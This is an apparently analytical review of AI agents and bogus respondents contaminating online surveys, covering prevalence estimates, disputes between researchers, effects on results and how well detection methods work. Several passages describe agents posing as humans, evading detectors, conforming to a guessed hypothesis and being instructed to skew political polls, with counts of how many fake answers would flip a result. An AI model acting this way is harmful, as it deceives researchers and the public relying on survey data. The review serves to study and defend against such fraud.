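Counting AI respondents requires different tests. Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions, from first-party panels, marketplace samples and hybrids of the two. A detector built by Prolific checked for signs of automation in the software environment where each survey ran. It flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% (about 4 in a condition of 400) everywhere else.

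Even the MTurk respondents may not have been AI. Their answers were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, whereas three chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses therefore probably came from old-fashioned scripts. His team concluded that differences in human data quality between types of platform had several times the effect of agents and AI-assisted answers.

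Prolific funded the study. Two of the seven authors work there and a third used to advise the company, while the other four told Retraction Watch that it had not paid them. The study used the detector that caught every agent and cleared all 124 humans in the company's own trial. Prolific has not released the detector, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The detector may miss agents unlike the five the company tried it on, which would make the low result an undercount. False alarms would only push the result up. The study's participants had high approval ratings, which may have lowered the rates.

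Zhang and colleagues compared in-person and online participants using five tests, chosen from 12 because almost no humans failed them and many commercial AI agents did. In person, 2.4% of 211 people failed at least one of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch.

These are not yet shares of AI respondents, because some humans fail and some agents pass. Two error rates are needed to correct for this: the false-positive rate, and the sensitivity, which is the share of AI respondents that the tests catch. The flagged group consists of the AI respondents who were caught plus the humans who failed by mistake:

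flagged = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the tests catch 95% of AI respondents and 2.4% of humans fail them, the AI share on Prolific is (6 − 2.4) / (95 − 2.4), or about 3.9%. About five of the 12 Prolific respondents who failed would then be human. The last column of the table shows the results if 5% of humans fail online instead of 2.4%.

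| Platform | Respondents | Failed a test | AI share if 2.4% of humans fail | AI share if 5% of humans fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |

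The correction matters most where AI respondents are rare. A small change in the false-positive rate removes most of the estimated share on Prolific but barely changes it on MTurk. The samples are also small enough that, from sampling error alone, Prolific's true share could be anywhere from zero to about 8%. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Prolific respondents and the people they tested in person.

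Humans probably fail more often online. Research assistants supervised the in-person participants, who had little chance to look up an answer or paste one from another window, as people at home can. Someone who copies a question into a chatbot may also copy hidden text meant for agents, and so fail a test for AI respondents even though a human is taking the survey. Even for in-person participants, the 2.4% may be slightly too low, because the team used the same 211 people to choose the tests and to measure how often humans failed them. This probably matters little, since the rejected tests that humans failed had human failure rates above 16%.

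The 95% sensitivity is only an assumption. Agents working alone failed the tests every time, unless their designer knew the tests. But when a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser through the survey, only 67% of runs failed, and at that sensitivity Prolific's share would be 5.6%. One agent, whose designer knew the tests fully and could practice on the survey, was never caught. Each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1, so nobody would have used that agent to earn money.

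The single best test, which examined typing, comes closer to Gordon's results for Prolific. None of the in-person participants failed it, and 1.5% of Prolific participants did. The two teams still disagree about other sources, since 11.8% of the Qualtrics panel failed the typing test, while Gordon and colleagues found at most 1% on every platform except MTurk. Careless people who paste their answers could explain some of this difference, as could agents that Prolific's detector misses. Running both sets of tests on the same respondents would help settle it.

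The highest failure rate in the Zhang study came from MTurk, and on every other platform fewer than 20% of respondents failed a test. Zhang and colleagues call the failures "potential AI" and conclude that some platforms currently have a low rate of agents. A commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), goes beyond these data when it says that AI agents posing as humans are already corrupting the surveys through which societies observe themselves.

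### Westwood and Frederick against Rothschild and colleagues

A sharp public argument about these numbers began in February 2026, when PNAS published a short reply by Westwood and Frederick to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, with the words "empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial" in its title. Westwood and Frederick had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Sehgal and colleagues give the rate they found as 4.4%.

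Rothschild and colleagues sent PNAS a rebuttal on February 27. The journal rejected it on May 22, and they posted it unchanged. Their general complaint was that Westwood conflates different kinds of AI use, but they also criticized the audit itself. They saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had applied the known methods for discouraging and filtering out AI-assisted answers, so they thought the rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see after routine checks. They also objected that the reply did not provide the questionnaire, the sampling procedure or the analysis, so nobody could tell whether the figure reflected AI use or a quirk of the method.

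The complaint about conflation is strong. Typing and pasting can reveal text that a participant took from a chatbot, but a 4.4% rate of suspicious typing is weak evidence of autonomous agents. The complaint about missing materials is also fair, especially since Zhang and colleagues later posted their data and materials publicly. The point about routine checks is less convincing, because researchers need to know the raw rate to decide which checks are worth using, and Asher and colleagues still found about 9% with deterrents in place.

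Prolific has money at stake. The letter's two authors with ties to the company, Gordon and David Rothschild, also worked on the study that found so few agents. In May 2026 Prolific's chief executive cited that study in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), which also promoted the company's detector and its guarantee to refund customers twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. A low rate makes Prolific's participant pool look safe, and some public worry helps sell the detector. Neither man has consistently played down AI use, though. Both co-wrote Veselovsky's work on crowd workers, which produced some of the highest estimates, and in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* Gordon calls AI-assisted answers "real, relatively common".

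Westwood has a reputational stake. In April 2026 he received a PNAS prize for his 2025 paper on the survey-taking agent, while the journal was still considering the rebuttal. The timing is awkward, but it does not show that the prize affected the decision. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), he argues that the technology to verify real participants already exists and only the will to use it is missing. Retraction Watch reports that he declined an invitation to collaborate on Gordon's study. His objection that outsiders cannot examine Prolific's detector is much the same as the letter's objection to his own audit.

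Rothschild's side has the better case on how common AI answers currently are in vetted pools. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, found a rate less than a quarter of Westwood and Frederick's, and Zhang's university team could not distinguish the failure rate on Prolific from that of people in a room. But this evidence does not apply to surveys that anyone with a link can answer. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that foot-care researchers launched in September 2025 and planned to advertise through professional and social media networks. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

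## How much can a few AI answers change a result?

Whether a psychologist can use results from a platform depends both on the share of answers that AI supplies, such as 1% or 10%, and on how those answers differ from human ones.

### Mixing human and AI answers

Let c be the contaminated share of a sample. If an experiment compares two groups and both contain the same share, then:

observed effect = (1 − c) × human effect + c × AI effect

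Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 9 percentage points. Random answers show no effect, so if they make up 10% of the sample, the measured effect will be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 points. The required sample size is proportional to one over the square of the effect, so the study needs about 23% more participants (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23) to have the same chance of detecting it. The extra participants cost money, but the random answers don't create a false finding.

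AI respondents that react more strongly than people inflate the observed effect. In one of Westwood's tests, the agent showed an effect of about 34 points, while humans showed 9. If such agents made up 10% of the sample, the observed effect would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points.

The formula also works for simple percentages, where random answers can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare trait. If 1% of people have the trait and 5% of the sample picks yes or no at random, the survey's estimate will be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, more than three times the true figure.

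| Contaminated share | 9-point effect mixed with random answers | 9-point effect mixed with agents showing 34 points | Trait held by 1%, mixed with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.91 | 9.25 | 1.49% |
| 5% | 8.55 | 10.25 | 3.45% |
| 10% | 8.10 | 11.50 | 5.90% |
| 40% | 5.40 | 19.00 | 20.60% |

If 1% of answers come from AI, the rate of ChatGPT use that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the experiment's result barely changes, but the rare trait looks 50% more common than it is. At 40%, about the share of MTurk respondents who failed an AI test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, none of the results is usable.

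Random assignment spreads bogus respondents roughly evenly between the two groups, as the formula requires. But the shares of AI-assisted answers can still differ if one group gets a longer or duller task that leads more people to use a chatbot.

### Agents that give the expected answer

The 34 points come from Westwood's study of demand effects, the distortions when participants guess the hypothesis and answer to confirm it. He had his agent complete two well-known political science experiments and then asked it to guess their purpose. One, which Tomz and Weeks published in 2013, tests whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy.

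The agent correctly guessed the study's purpose in 84.7% of runs about a democracy and 96.3% of runs about a non-democracy. It supported a strike in 23% of runs when the target was a democracy and 57% when it was not. Westwood reports that human support in a 2019 replication was 41% for democracies and 50% for non-democracies. The agent's gap between the two conditions was 24 points larger than the gap in that replication and 22 points larger than the gap in the original study.

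Westwood concludes that the agent inferred the hypothesis and conformed to it. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the agent guessed the hypothesis after it had answered, and a correct guess doesn't show that the hypothesis shaped the answer. Language models also exaggerate differences when there is no experimental treatment whose purpose they could guess. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, playing survey respondents, overstated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold, apparently because it relied on stereotypes of the people it was playing. Westwood's agent also almost never chose "neither favor nor oppose", while about a fifth of the humans did. That difference alone would widen the gap somewhat.

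Disguising the hypothesis should help if agents are trying to please the researcher, but it won't if they simply exaggerate. Giving the agent the same scenario with a false account of what the researcher expects would help separate the two explanations.

The second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, moved the agent only 3 points further than it had moved people. At 10% contamination, that would add 0.3 points to the measured effect, which is too small to detect in an ordinary study. Two experiments on one model are not enough to show which result is more typical.

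Agents could also produce an effect where people show none. If 10% of a sample were agents with a 34-point gap and the humans had none, the study would show a 3.4-point gap. It would need about 3,300 participants for an even chance of that gap being statistically significant, and most psychology experiments are much smaller. At 1% contamination, it would need more than 300,000.

Studies of personality or attitudes face a related problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that language models' answers to related questionnaire items agree with one another more closely than people's do. A researcher who plans a study from such data will expect too large an effect and recruit too few people.

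### How many fake answers would flip a poll?

A political operative, unlike someone cheating for the pay, has a reason to push a result in a particular direction. Westwood tested this kind of manipulation by adding a sentence or two to his AI agent's instructions. When he told it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, it named China as America's main military rival in 11.7% of runs, down from 86.3%. When he told it to favor the Republicans, its support for the Republican 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. When he told it to favor the Democrats, its support for the Republican candidate fell to 1%. In both partisan tests, it still reported its persona's party.

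He then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 such answers would have been enough to change which candidate led. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of that size, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Reversing a 20-point lead would take more than 300. The leads in these polls were already within the margins of error, so a careful reader would not have relied on them.

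By Westwood's second count, it takes 55 to 97 fake answers to put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. Both ends of that range are 45 higher than in the first count, and the 45 extra answers produce a lead of just under 3 points. That is roughly the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, so exceeding it would take about 80 extra answers instead of 45.

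Both counts assume that every fake answer favors the same candidate, gets into the sample and survives the pollster's checks. The first assumption is reasonable given how obedient the agent was. Weighting the sample by party would not help much, because the agents report a normal mix of parties. The hard part is getting enough accounts into the panel and the sample. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker who wants 50 of them needs about 3,000 accounts in the panel. Agents that respond to invitations faster than people do could manage with fewer, but the operation would still be much bigger than "10 to 52" suggests. Westwood thinks polls that recruit from random addresses are probably immune.

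Westwood also simulated an attack on a polling average. Fewer than 30 fake answers in each of five 1,500-person polls, out of ten, turned a narrow lead into an apparent tie. Thirty answers move a poll of that size by about 2 points, and doing this in five of the ten polls moves the average by about 1, so the attack works only on a lead of about that size. The attack is worrying because no single poll would look odd.

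### The Americans who drank bleach

The best-documented case of bogus answers producing an alarming finding is a May 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which did not involve AI. The CDC asked an online opt-in panel about cleaning habits during the pandemic. It reported that 39% of respondents had done something risky to prevent COVID-19, such as washing food with bleach, and that 4% had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. Four percent of American adults would be about 10 million people.

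Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey that summer with 600 and then 688 people, using the same wording and sample provider. To catch bogus respondents, they added questions that asked participants to match a word with a related one, or asked about impossible things, such as whether they had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. In the second sample, anyone who reported a dangerous practice also had to confirm that they had really done it, and on purpose. Every report of swallowing or gargling a cleaning product came from someone the team classed as a problematic respondent.

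By the mixture formula, if nobody drank bleach and bogus respondents said yes half the time, they would need to make up only 8% of the sample to produce the CDC's 4%. Litman and colleagues cite estimates that bogus respondents make up 4 to 30% of opt-in panels.

Litman's company sells this kind of screening, but records from outside the survey support him. American poison centers took 28,158 calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020, up from 25,021 a year earlier, and half of the calls concerned children under five. Those figures make it unlikely that millions of adults gargled bleach, but the study can't rule out that some did. Even if all 1,288 participants had passed the checks and none had reported doing it, the true rate could still be about 0.2%, or some 600,000 adults.

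Bogus answers can also create relationships between rare traits. Suppose two unrelated traits each occur in 1% of people, and 5% of a sample answers both questions at random. The survey will show a correlation of 0.34 between the traits, because random clickers make up most of the people who report either one. That is larger than the median effect of 0.25 that Tyner and colleagues found in published papers. Something similar happened in a large American study of adolescents, where interviewers could confirm only 2 of 253 reported artificial limbs. The people who made false claims also gave extreme answers about their behavior. According to Litman and colleagues, removing these people from the data led to retractions of published reports.

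The bleach survey shows that careless people can add bias as well as random noise that hides effects. Westwood draws too neat a contrast by attributing the noise to careless people and the bias to reasoning agents. For rare behaviors, careless people may even be the bigger danger, because an agent that never claims to have visited the moon would probably also deny drinking bleach.

### Polite and repetitive text

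People most often use chatbots for written answers, where the distortion is harder to quantify. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero compared AI-generated text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. Zulkey reports that the humans used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The AI text was consistently more neutral and abstract. Xu and Malkin, summarizing the same work, say that AI answers are less diverse and more positive.

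A study of prejudice with many such answers would underestimate it. Janet Xu gives the example of a workplace survey that wrongly suggests discrimination is not a problem. AI answers can also distort comparisons between groups, because men, Republicans, Black participants and graduates were more likely to say they had used AI for writing. If AI made answers 20 points warmer, and 10% of men and 2% of women used it, men would appear 1.6 points warmer than women even if the two groups felt the same.

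The comparison probably overstates the effect on real studies. Participants most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts, and an answer that AI has only polished still gives the participant's own opinion. In 2024 Xu did not think AI use was widespread enough to require corrections or retractions.

*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much AI-generated answers distort real survey results. The team went back to four surveys of students and software developers that they had run mainly through Prolific. Two researchers read the written answers and marked those that looked AI-generated, mostly because they resembled one another in structure and phrasing. The team then removed the participants who gave those answers and repeated the analysis.

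| Survey | Participants removed | Largest change in a closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Technology education in the Global South | 19 of 81 | First-generation students: 40.7% to 35.5% |
| Cheating with AI | 29 of 145 | Black participants: 29.7% to 23.3% |
| Safe spaces in education | 41 of 133 | Aware of safe spaces: 67.7% to 62.0% |
| Developers' use of AI | 9 of 128 | Often think about language models: 42.2% to 38.7% |

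These changes are small for such heavy contamination. In the safe-spaces survey, the suspects made up 31% of the sample, yet removing them moved the main result by less than 6 points. The published percentages imply that about 80% of the suspects said they knew of safe spaces, against 62% of the others. By the formula, the shift is 31% of that 18-point difference, or a little under 6 points.

Removing the suspect responses changed the written results more. In the safe-spaces survey, the number of answers about being free to make mistakes and ask questions fell from 20 to 6, and all three mentions of code review disappeared. In the cheating survey, the number of students who described using AI to generate code fell from 23 to 11. The broad themes remained in all four surveys, but many of the vivid quotations a researcher might have chosen were in the suspect responses.

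The method itself produced part of this result, because the researchers removed answers for being repetitive and then found that repetitive themes had shrunk. They also could not know who had used AI. In the cheating survey, the percentages imply that they removed about 37% of the Black participants and 13% of everyone else. Fraudsters may have claimed to be Black, or the researchers may have mistaken some genuine students' writing for AI, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

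### A consultation with 90,835 automated responses

In late 2023 the British government invited anyone to comment online on its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the health department received 118,756 responses and judged 90,835 of them to be automated. Many were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses, and they did not follow the path a person would take through the form. Among the remaining 27,921 responses, 79.6% of those that answered the question about disposable vapes wanted restrictions and 18% did not.

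Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore analyzed the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. It was the first documented case of its kind in a formal public health consultation, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all the flagged responses opposed the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), citing the study, reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared opposed if the department had counted them. About 17,000 flagged responses would have been enough to cancel out the majority in favor, far fewer than the sender submitted.

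Nothing in the evidence shows that a language model was involved, although The Guardian described the senders as AI bots. The flagged responses contained no written text, and all but two answered just three multiple-choice questions, which a simple script could do. Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender. They also could not check the department's classification, because the department refused to release the technical records. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

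## How well can AI answers be detected?

An AI respondent that takes one survey at a normal pace leaves less evidence than the mass of automated responses to the vaping consultation did. Researchers can look for signs of AI in the answers, the participant's typing and mouse movements, the browser, and the account's behavior across earlier studies. Some of these methods now catch most ordinary agents. But because AI answers are rare in well-run participant pools, even a fairly accurate test can flag more humans than agents in them.

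### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people take a survey and 1% of them are AI respondents. A test catches 95% of AI respondents and wrongly flags 2.4% of humans, the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person. It will flag 95 of the 100 AI respondents and about 238 of the 9,900 humans. Only 95 of the 333 flagged participants, or 29%, are AI. In general:

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

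If 10% of participants were AI respondents, 81% of the flags would be correct, and if 40% were, 96% would be. When AI respondents are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, only 30% of flags would be correct even if the test caught every AI respondent, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.6% would raise that share to 62%.

Some advertised accuracy figures are less impressive when few answers come from AI. Prolific says that 98.7% of the answers its check flags as AI-written really are, and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers. Both figures can hold only if at least 31% of the answers in the test came from AI. In a study where 1% did, at most 63% of the flags would be right at the same false-positive rate.

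### Seven methods on one survey

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a test in which Prolific hid seven detection methods in one survey. Five AI agents each took the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The human participants came from Prolific and had the highest approval ratings. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

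| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right if 1% of participants were AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check for agents | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| reCAPTCHA risk score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Questions that people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 2% |

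The last three methods are nearly useless for finding agents, because they do little better than picking participants at random, which would be right 1% of the time. Mouse tracking and reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for scoring how likely a visitor is to be a bot, look excellent in a sample that is half agents. But in an ordinary study, where agents are much rarer, most of the participants they flagged would be human.

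### Questions meant to trip up an AI

Attention checks may remove humans at a higher rate than agents. In CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, a company white paper, 91.6% of agents passed all four checks, compared with 88.4% of humans. One check tested whether participants would claim to belong to an invented group.

Simple checks are still useful against people who use a chatbot for part of a survey. Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants, even though the leading chatbots got it right. The suspected AI users had probably pasted in answers to the open questions and clicked through the rest carelessly.

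In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys* (2025), Martherus, Podkul and colleagues ran Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, through a survey 100 times. Hidden questions and instructions did not catch it, apparently because it read the page as displayed. Consistency checks worked only when the researchers gave it no persona. Its stated age and year of birth agreed 28% of the time in those runs, but always agreed when it had a persona.

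Tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people were better at detecting Operator. When the survey asked for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language, Operator nearly always wrote one. But such tasks have since become less effective. Westwood's agent declined almost all of them, and in Prolific's test three of the five agents claimed not to know the answer more often than the humans did. These tasks can also flag people who know the answer.

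The opposite approach is to ask about something that people see easily but an AI does not. Affonso's *Brief Commentary* (2026) proposes "cognitive traps", such as visual puzzles that exploit weaknesses in how AI models process images. They caught 97.1% of 526 agents and flagged 4.1% of 1,007 Prolific participants. Prolific's version, which used three tasks including two modified optical illusions, flagged 29% of humans, so researchers need to test a trap on people before relying on it. Visual traps may also exclude people with poor eyesight. Across 34 models, newer ones solved some traps but failed others that earlier models had passed. This suggests that researchers can keep finding new traps but will have to keep replacing them.

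### What text classifiers can tell

A text classifier scores how much a piece of writing resembles AI output. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six classifiers on ASURRE, a benchmark built from three surveys that people answered before 2020. The surveys covered PhD students' experiences, researchers' use of social media and mental health in the technology industry. They paired the human answers with AI versions made in three ways. In the first, a model polished a person's answer. In the second, a model wrote an answer from the question alone. In the third, an agent received a description of a real participant, including their writing style, mood and level of English, and filled in the whole survey as that person.

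The team measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI response a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best classifier on each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 when a model had written the answers from scratch, and 0.64 to 0.74 on polished answers. Most detectors were close to guessing against the persona agents, where even the best detector for each survey and agent version averaged only 0.61. One detector often did worse than chance, rating the AI text as more human than the human text.

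Wang and colleagues then looked at each participant's answers together. In the mental health survey, people typically filled in 2 of the 10 text boxes, while agents filled in all 10. In the PhD survey, the shortest answer was typically 2 words for a person and 6 for an agent, and agents' answers varied less in length. They also stayed slightly closer to the wording of the questions. The team's detector compares these four features with those of five participants known to be human, then scores the participant on whichever feature looks most like AI. This raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

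The new detector is a clear improvement but still far from a usable test. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of humans, it caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 1% of participants were agents, about 5% of the participants it flagged would be agents. It also needs several text boxes per participant, and removing half of them cut the average AUROC to about 0.66.

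The benchmark may be harder than most real cases, since few people cheating for pay would have such a detailed portrait. It also leaves out typing and mouse movements, which often reveal more than the text. Answering optional questions is one of the most obvious signs of an AI agent, so the gain could shrink as designers make agents skip them. When the team told agents both to skip questions and to write less, the average fell to 0.66.

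### Typing, pasting and mouse movements

Researchers can use a keystroke log to check each flagged response by hand, as Asher and colleagues did in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. No text classifier allows this kind of check. But someone who pastes in answers drafted in a word processor leaves the same record as someone who pastes them from ChatGPT, and dictation or translation software may leave it too.

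Participants can also interfere with keystroke logging. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting in an MTurk survey, 13.7% of the responses arrived without keystroke data, possibly because those participants had disabled the logging script.

Counting how often a participant leaves the survey page is much less useful. Xu and Malkin found that a simple cutoff on this count agreed with their main test for AI use 79.9% of the time, but flagging nobody would have agreed 77% of the time. Completion time did not help either. Suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference may be due to chance. A rule against finishing too quickly would have missed most of them.

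Mouse movements reveal AI agents better than they reveal people who use a chatbot, because those people still move the mouse themselves. In Prolific's test, humans averaged 85 movements per page, while most agents averaged 6 to 10. According to CloudResearch, people's cursors curve, overshoot and correct themselves, while an agent's usually goes straight to the target. But participants on phones have no mouse, and people who navigate by keyboard because of a disability could be mistaken for agents. Gordon says researchers would probably have to set new cutoffs for each survey.

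Agents' behavior also differs between products. Operator pasted all its text, even when Martherus and colleagues told it to type. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT entered text one character at a time, and that another agent, Skyvern, behaved much like a person. A test that detects one agent may therefore miss another.

### Browsers and account histories

Websites can see details of a visitor's browser, device and internet connection, which together form a fingerprint. This was enough to identify Operator, because all its sessions had nearly identical settings and came from a narrow band of data-center addresses. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browser agents with people and found that browser fingerprints alone separated them poorly, partly because several agents shared the same fingerprint. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated them reliably.

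Unlike classifiers and keystroke logs, a browser check works on multiple-choice questions as well as text. But it cannot detect a person who reads answers from a chatbot on a second device. Checks for duplicate IP addresses may flag roommates who share a connection.

Platforms can look beyond one survey. Rothschild and colleagues note that first-party panels keep long-term behavior profiles and search for odd patterns across many accounts. This should help catch people like the few heavy users in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, whose habits no single researcher could have seen. But a new account has no history, and a purchased one may have a good history that someone else built. The accuracy tests that Prolific and CloudResearch have published cover completed surveys, so they don't measure how often account histories lead to mistakes.

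### Perfect scores that outsiders cannot check

Prolific's perfect score, which Retraction Watch also reported, is less certain than it sounds. None of the 124 humans were wrongly flagged, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of a study's participants were AI respondents, only 30% of flags would be right. The humans tested also had high approval ratings, which may have made them easier to recognize as human than ordinary members. Each AI agent took the survey 25 times with the same prompt, so the 125 runs are evidence about only five agents.

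CloudResearch's white paper reports a larger test, with more than 500 surveys completed by agents and more than 500 by humans. The company says its system flagged every agent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of humans. It also says the system classified the responses without information about which were AI, but it describes a statistical model fitted to labeled responses and does not mention a separate test set. A model tested on the same data used to fit it can look more accurate than it will be on new data.

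Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's tool. This is partly true of CloudResearch too, which calls its published list of signals "intentionally incomplete". The companies have a reason for secrecy, since the tests used by Zhang and colleagues never caught an agent whose designer fully knew them. But secrecy leaves customers relying on tests run by the seller.

The dispute is partly about whether agents can already imitate human movement. Leib Litman of CloudResearch told the Association for Psychological Science that no agent's behavior looks human on his company's measures. Westwood replied that his agent simulates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Gordon has publicly invited him to test it against Prolific's checks, but this apparently has not happened. An independent test of Westwood's agent against CloudResearch's and Prolific's tools would be more informative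 than further tests on commercial products.

CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* is a contest with a $50,000 prize for anyone whose agent gets past the company's detection. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are to mix 500 verified humans with 500 agents and publish the error rates, with a new round every three months. In mid-2026 the company said the first round was under way and that it expected results within weeks. MIT does not appear to have published any results by early December.

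The design would stop companies from grading their own work. The scoring is less suited to ordinary studies because, according to CloudResearch, detection rates and false positives will count equally. When 1% of participants are AI respondents, one extra percentage point of false positives affects 99 times as many participants as one extra point of missed agents. An unclaimed prize would be modest evidence at best that undetectable survey fraud does not exist yet, though CloudResearch argues it would be strong evidence. Someone with an undetectable agent might prefer to keep it secret and use it.

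### Pew's attempt to clean a poll

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from a real marketplace sample of 11,114 American adults. The Pew Research Center fielded the survey in November 2024, just after the presidential election.

One method used four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the participant had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had. The second method was Sentry, a CloudResearch product that asks a few questions before the survey and checks the participant's device. For the third, Pew asked participants for their name and address and kept only those it could match to a commercial list of voters.

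| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

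Trap questions and Sentry improved the data, but some of the improvement was guaranteed because both look for people who say yes to everything, so fewer such people remained. Sentry removed 3,406 more participants than the trap questions did but produced broadly similar results. This suggests that many of those additional participants were giving usable answers, though Pew had no way of knowing who was genuine.

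Matching participants to voter records made the data worse. About half of the participants declined to give their details. Only 3% of them said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give details, so matching excluded many careful people who valued their privacy. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though the details may not have been their own.

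All three methods made the estimate of the election result less accurate. Trump had won by about 2 points, but Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine participants. Bogus respondents had offset this bias by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump, probably because he was the winner. In an earlier Pew study, the same kind of respondent had claimed to have voted for Biden. Removing bogus respondents can therefore make an estimate less accurate, so the accuracy of the final estimate is not a good way to judge a screening method.

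The study provides little evidence about AI respondents. Pew classed only 1% of written answers as probable AI, and it may have missed subtler AI answers. An agent like Westwood's would probably also pass the trap questions.

### Who loses pay or drops out of the sample?

A false flag usually harms the participant more than the study. If the researcher in the 10,000-person example refused to pay for all flagged submissions, about 238 honest people would go unpaid. An honest person with a 2.4% chance of rejection in every study would average a 97.6% approval rate, just below the 98% that Xu and Malkin required of their participants. Over 1,750 submissions, about the average among the workers Sehgal and colleagues studied, that person could expect 42 wrongful rejections. CloudResearch permanently bans participants it catches using AI, so a single false flag could end someone's income from the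 site.

These calculations assume that mistakes are random, but the same person may fail repeatedly because of how they write or use a computer. Suppose 10% of participants are non-native English speakers, and a test wrongly flags 12% of them but only 1.3% of other people. The overall false-positive rate is still 2.4%. Removing everyone flagged would reduce the non-native share of the sample from 10% to 9%, which would barely change most results. But non-native speakers would be about nine times as likely as other participants to lose pay.

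Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that text classifiers can disadvantage non-native writers. Their own detector did not, and in their largest survey it flagged non-native participants less often than native speakers. They had to infer who was a native speaker from country or language settings, but the result shows this bias is avoidable.

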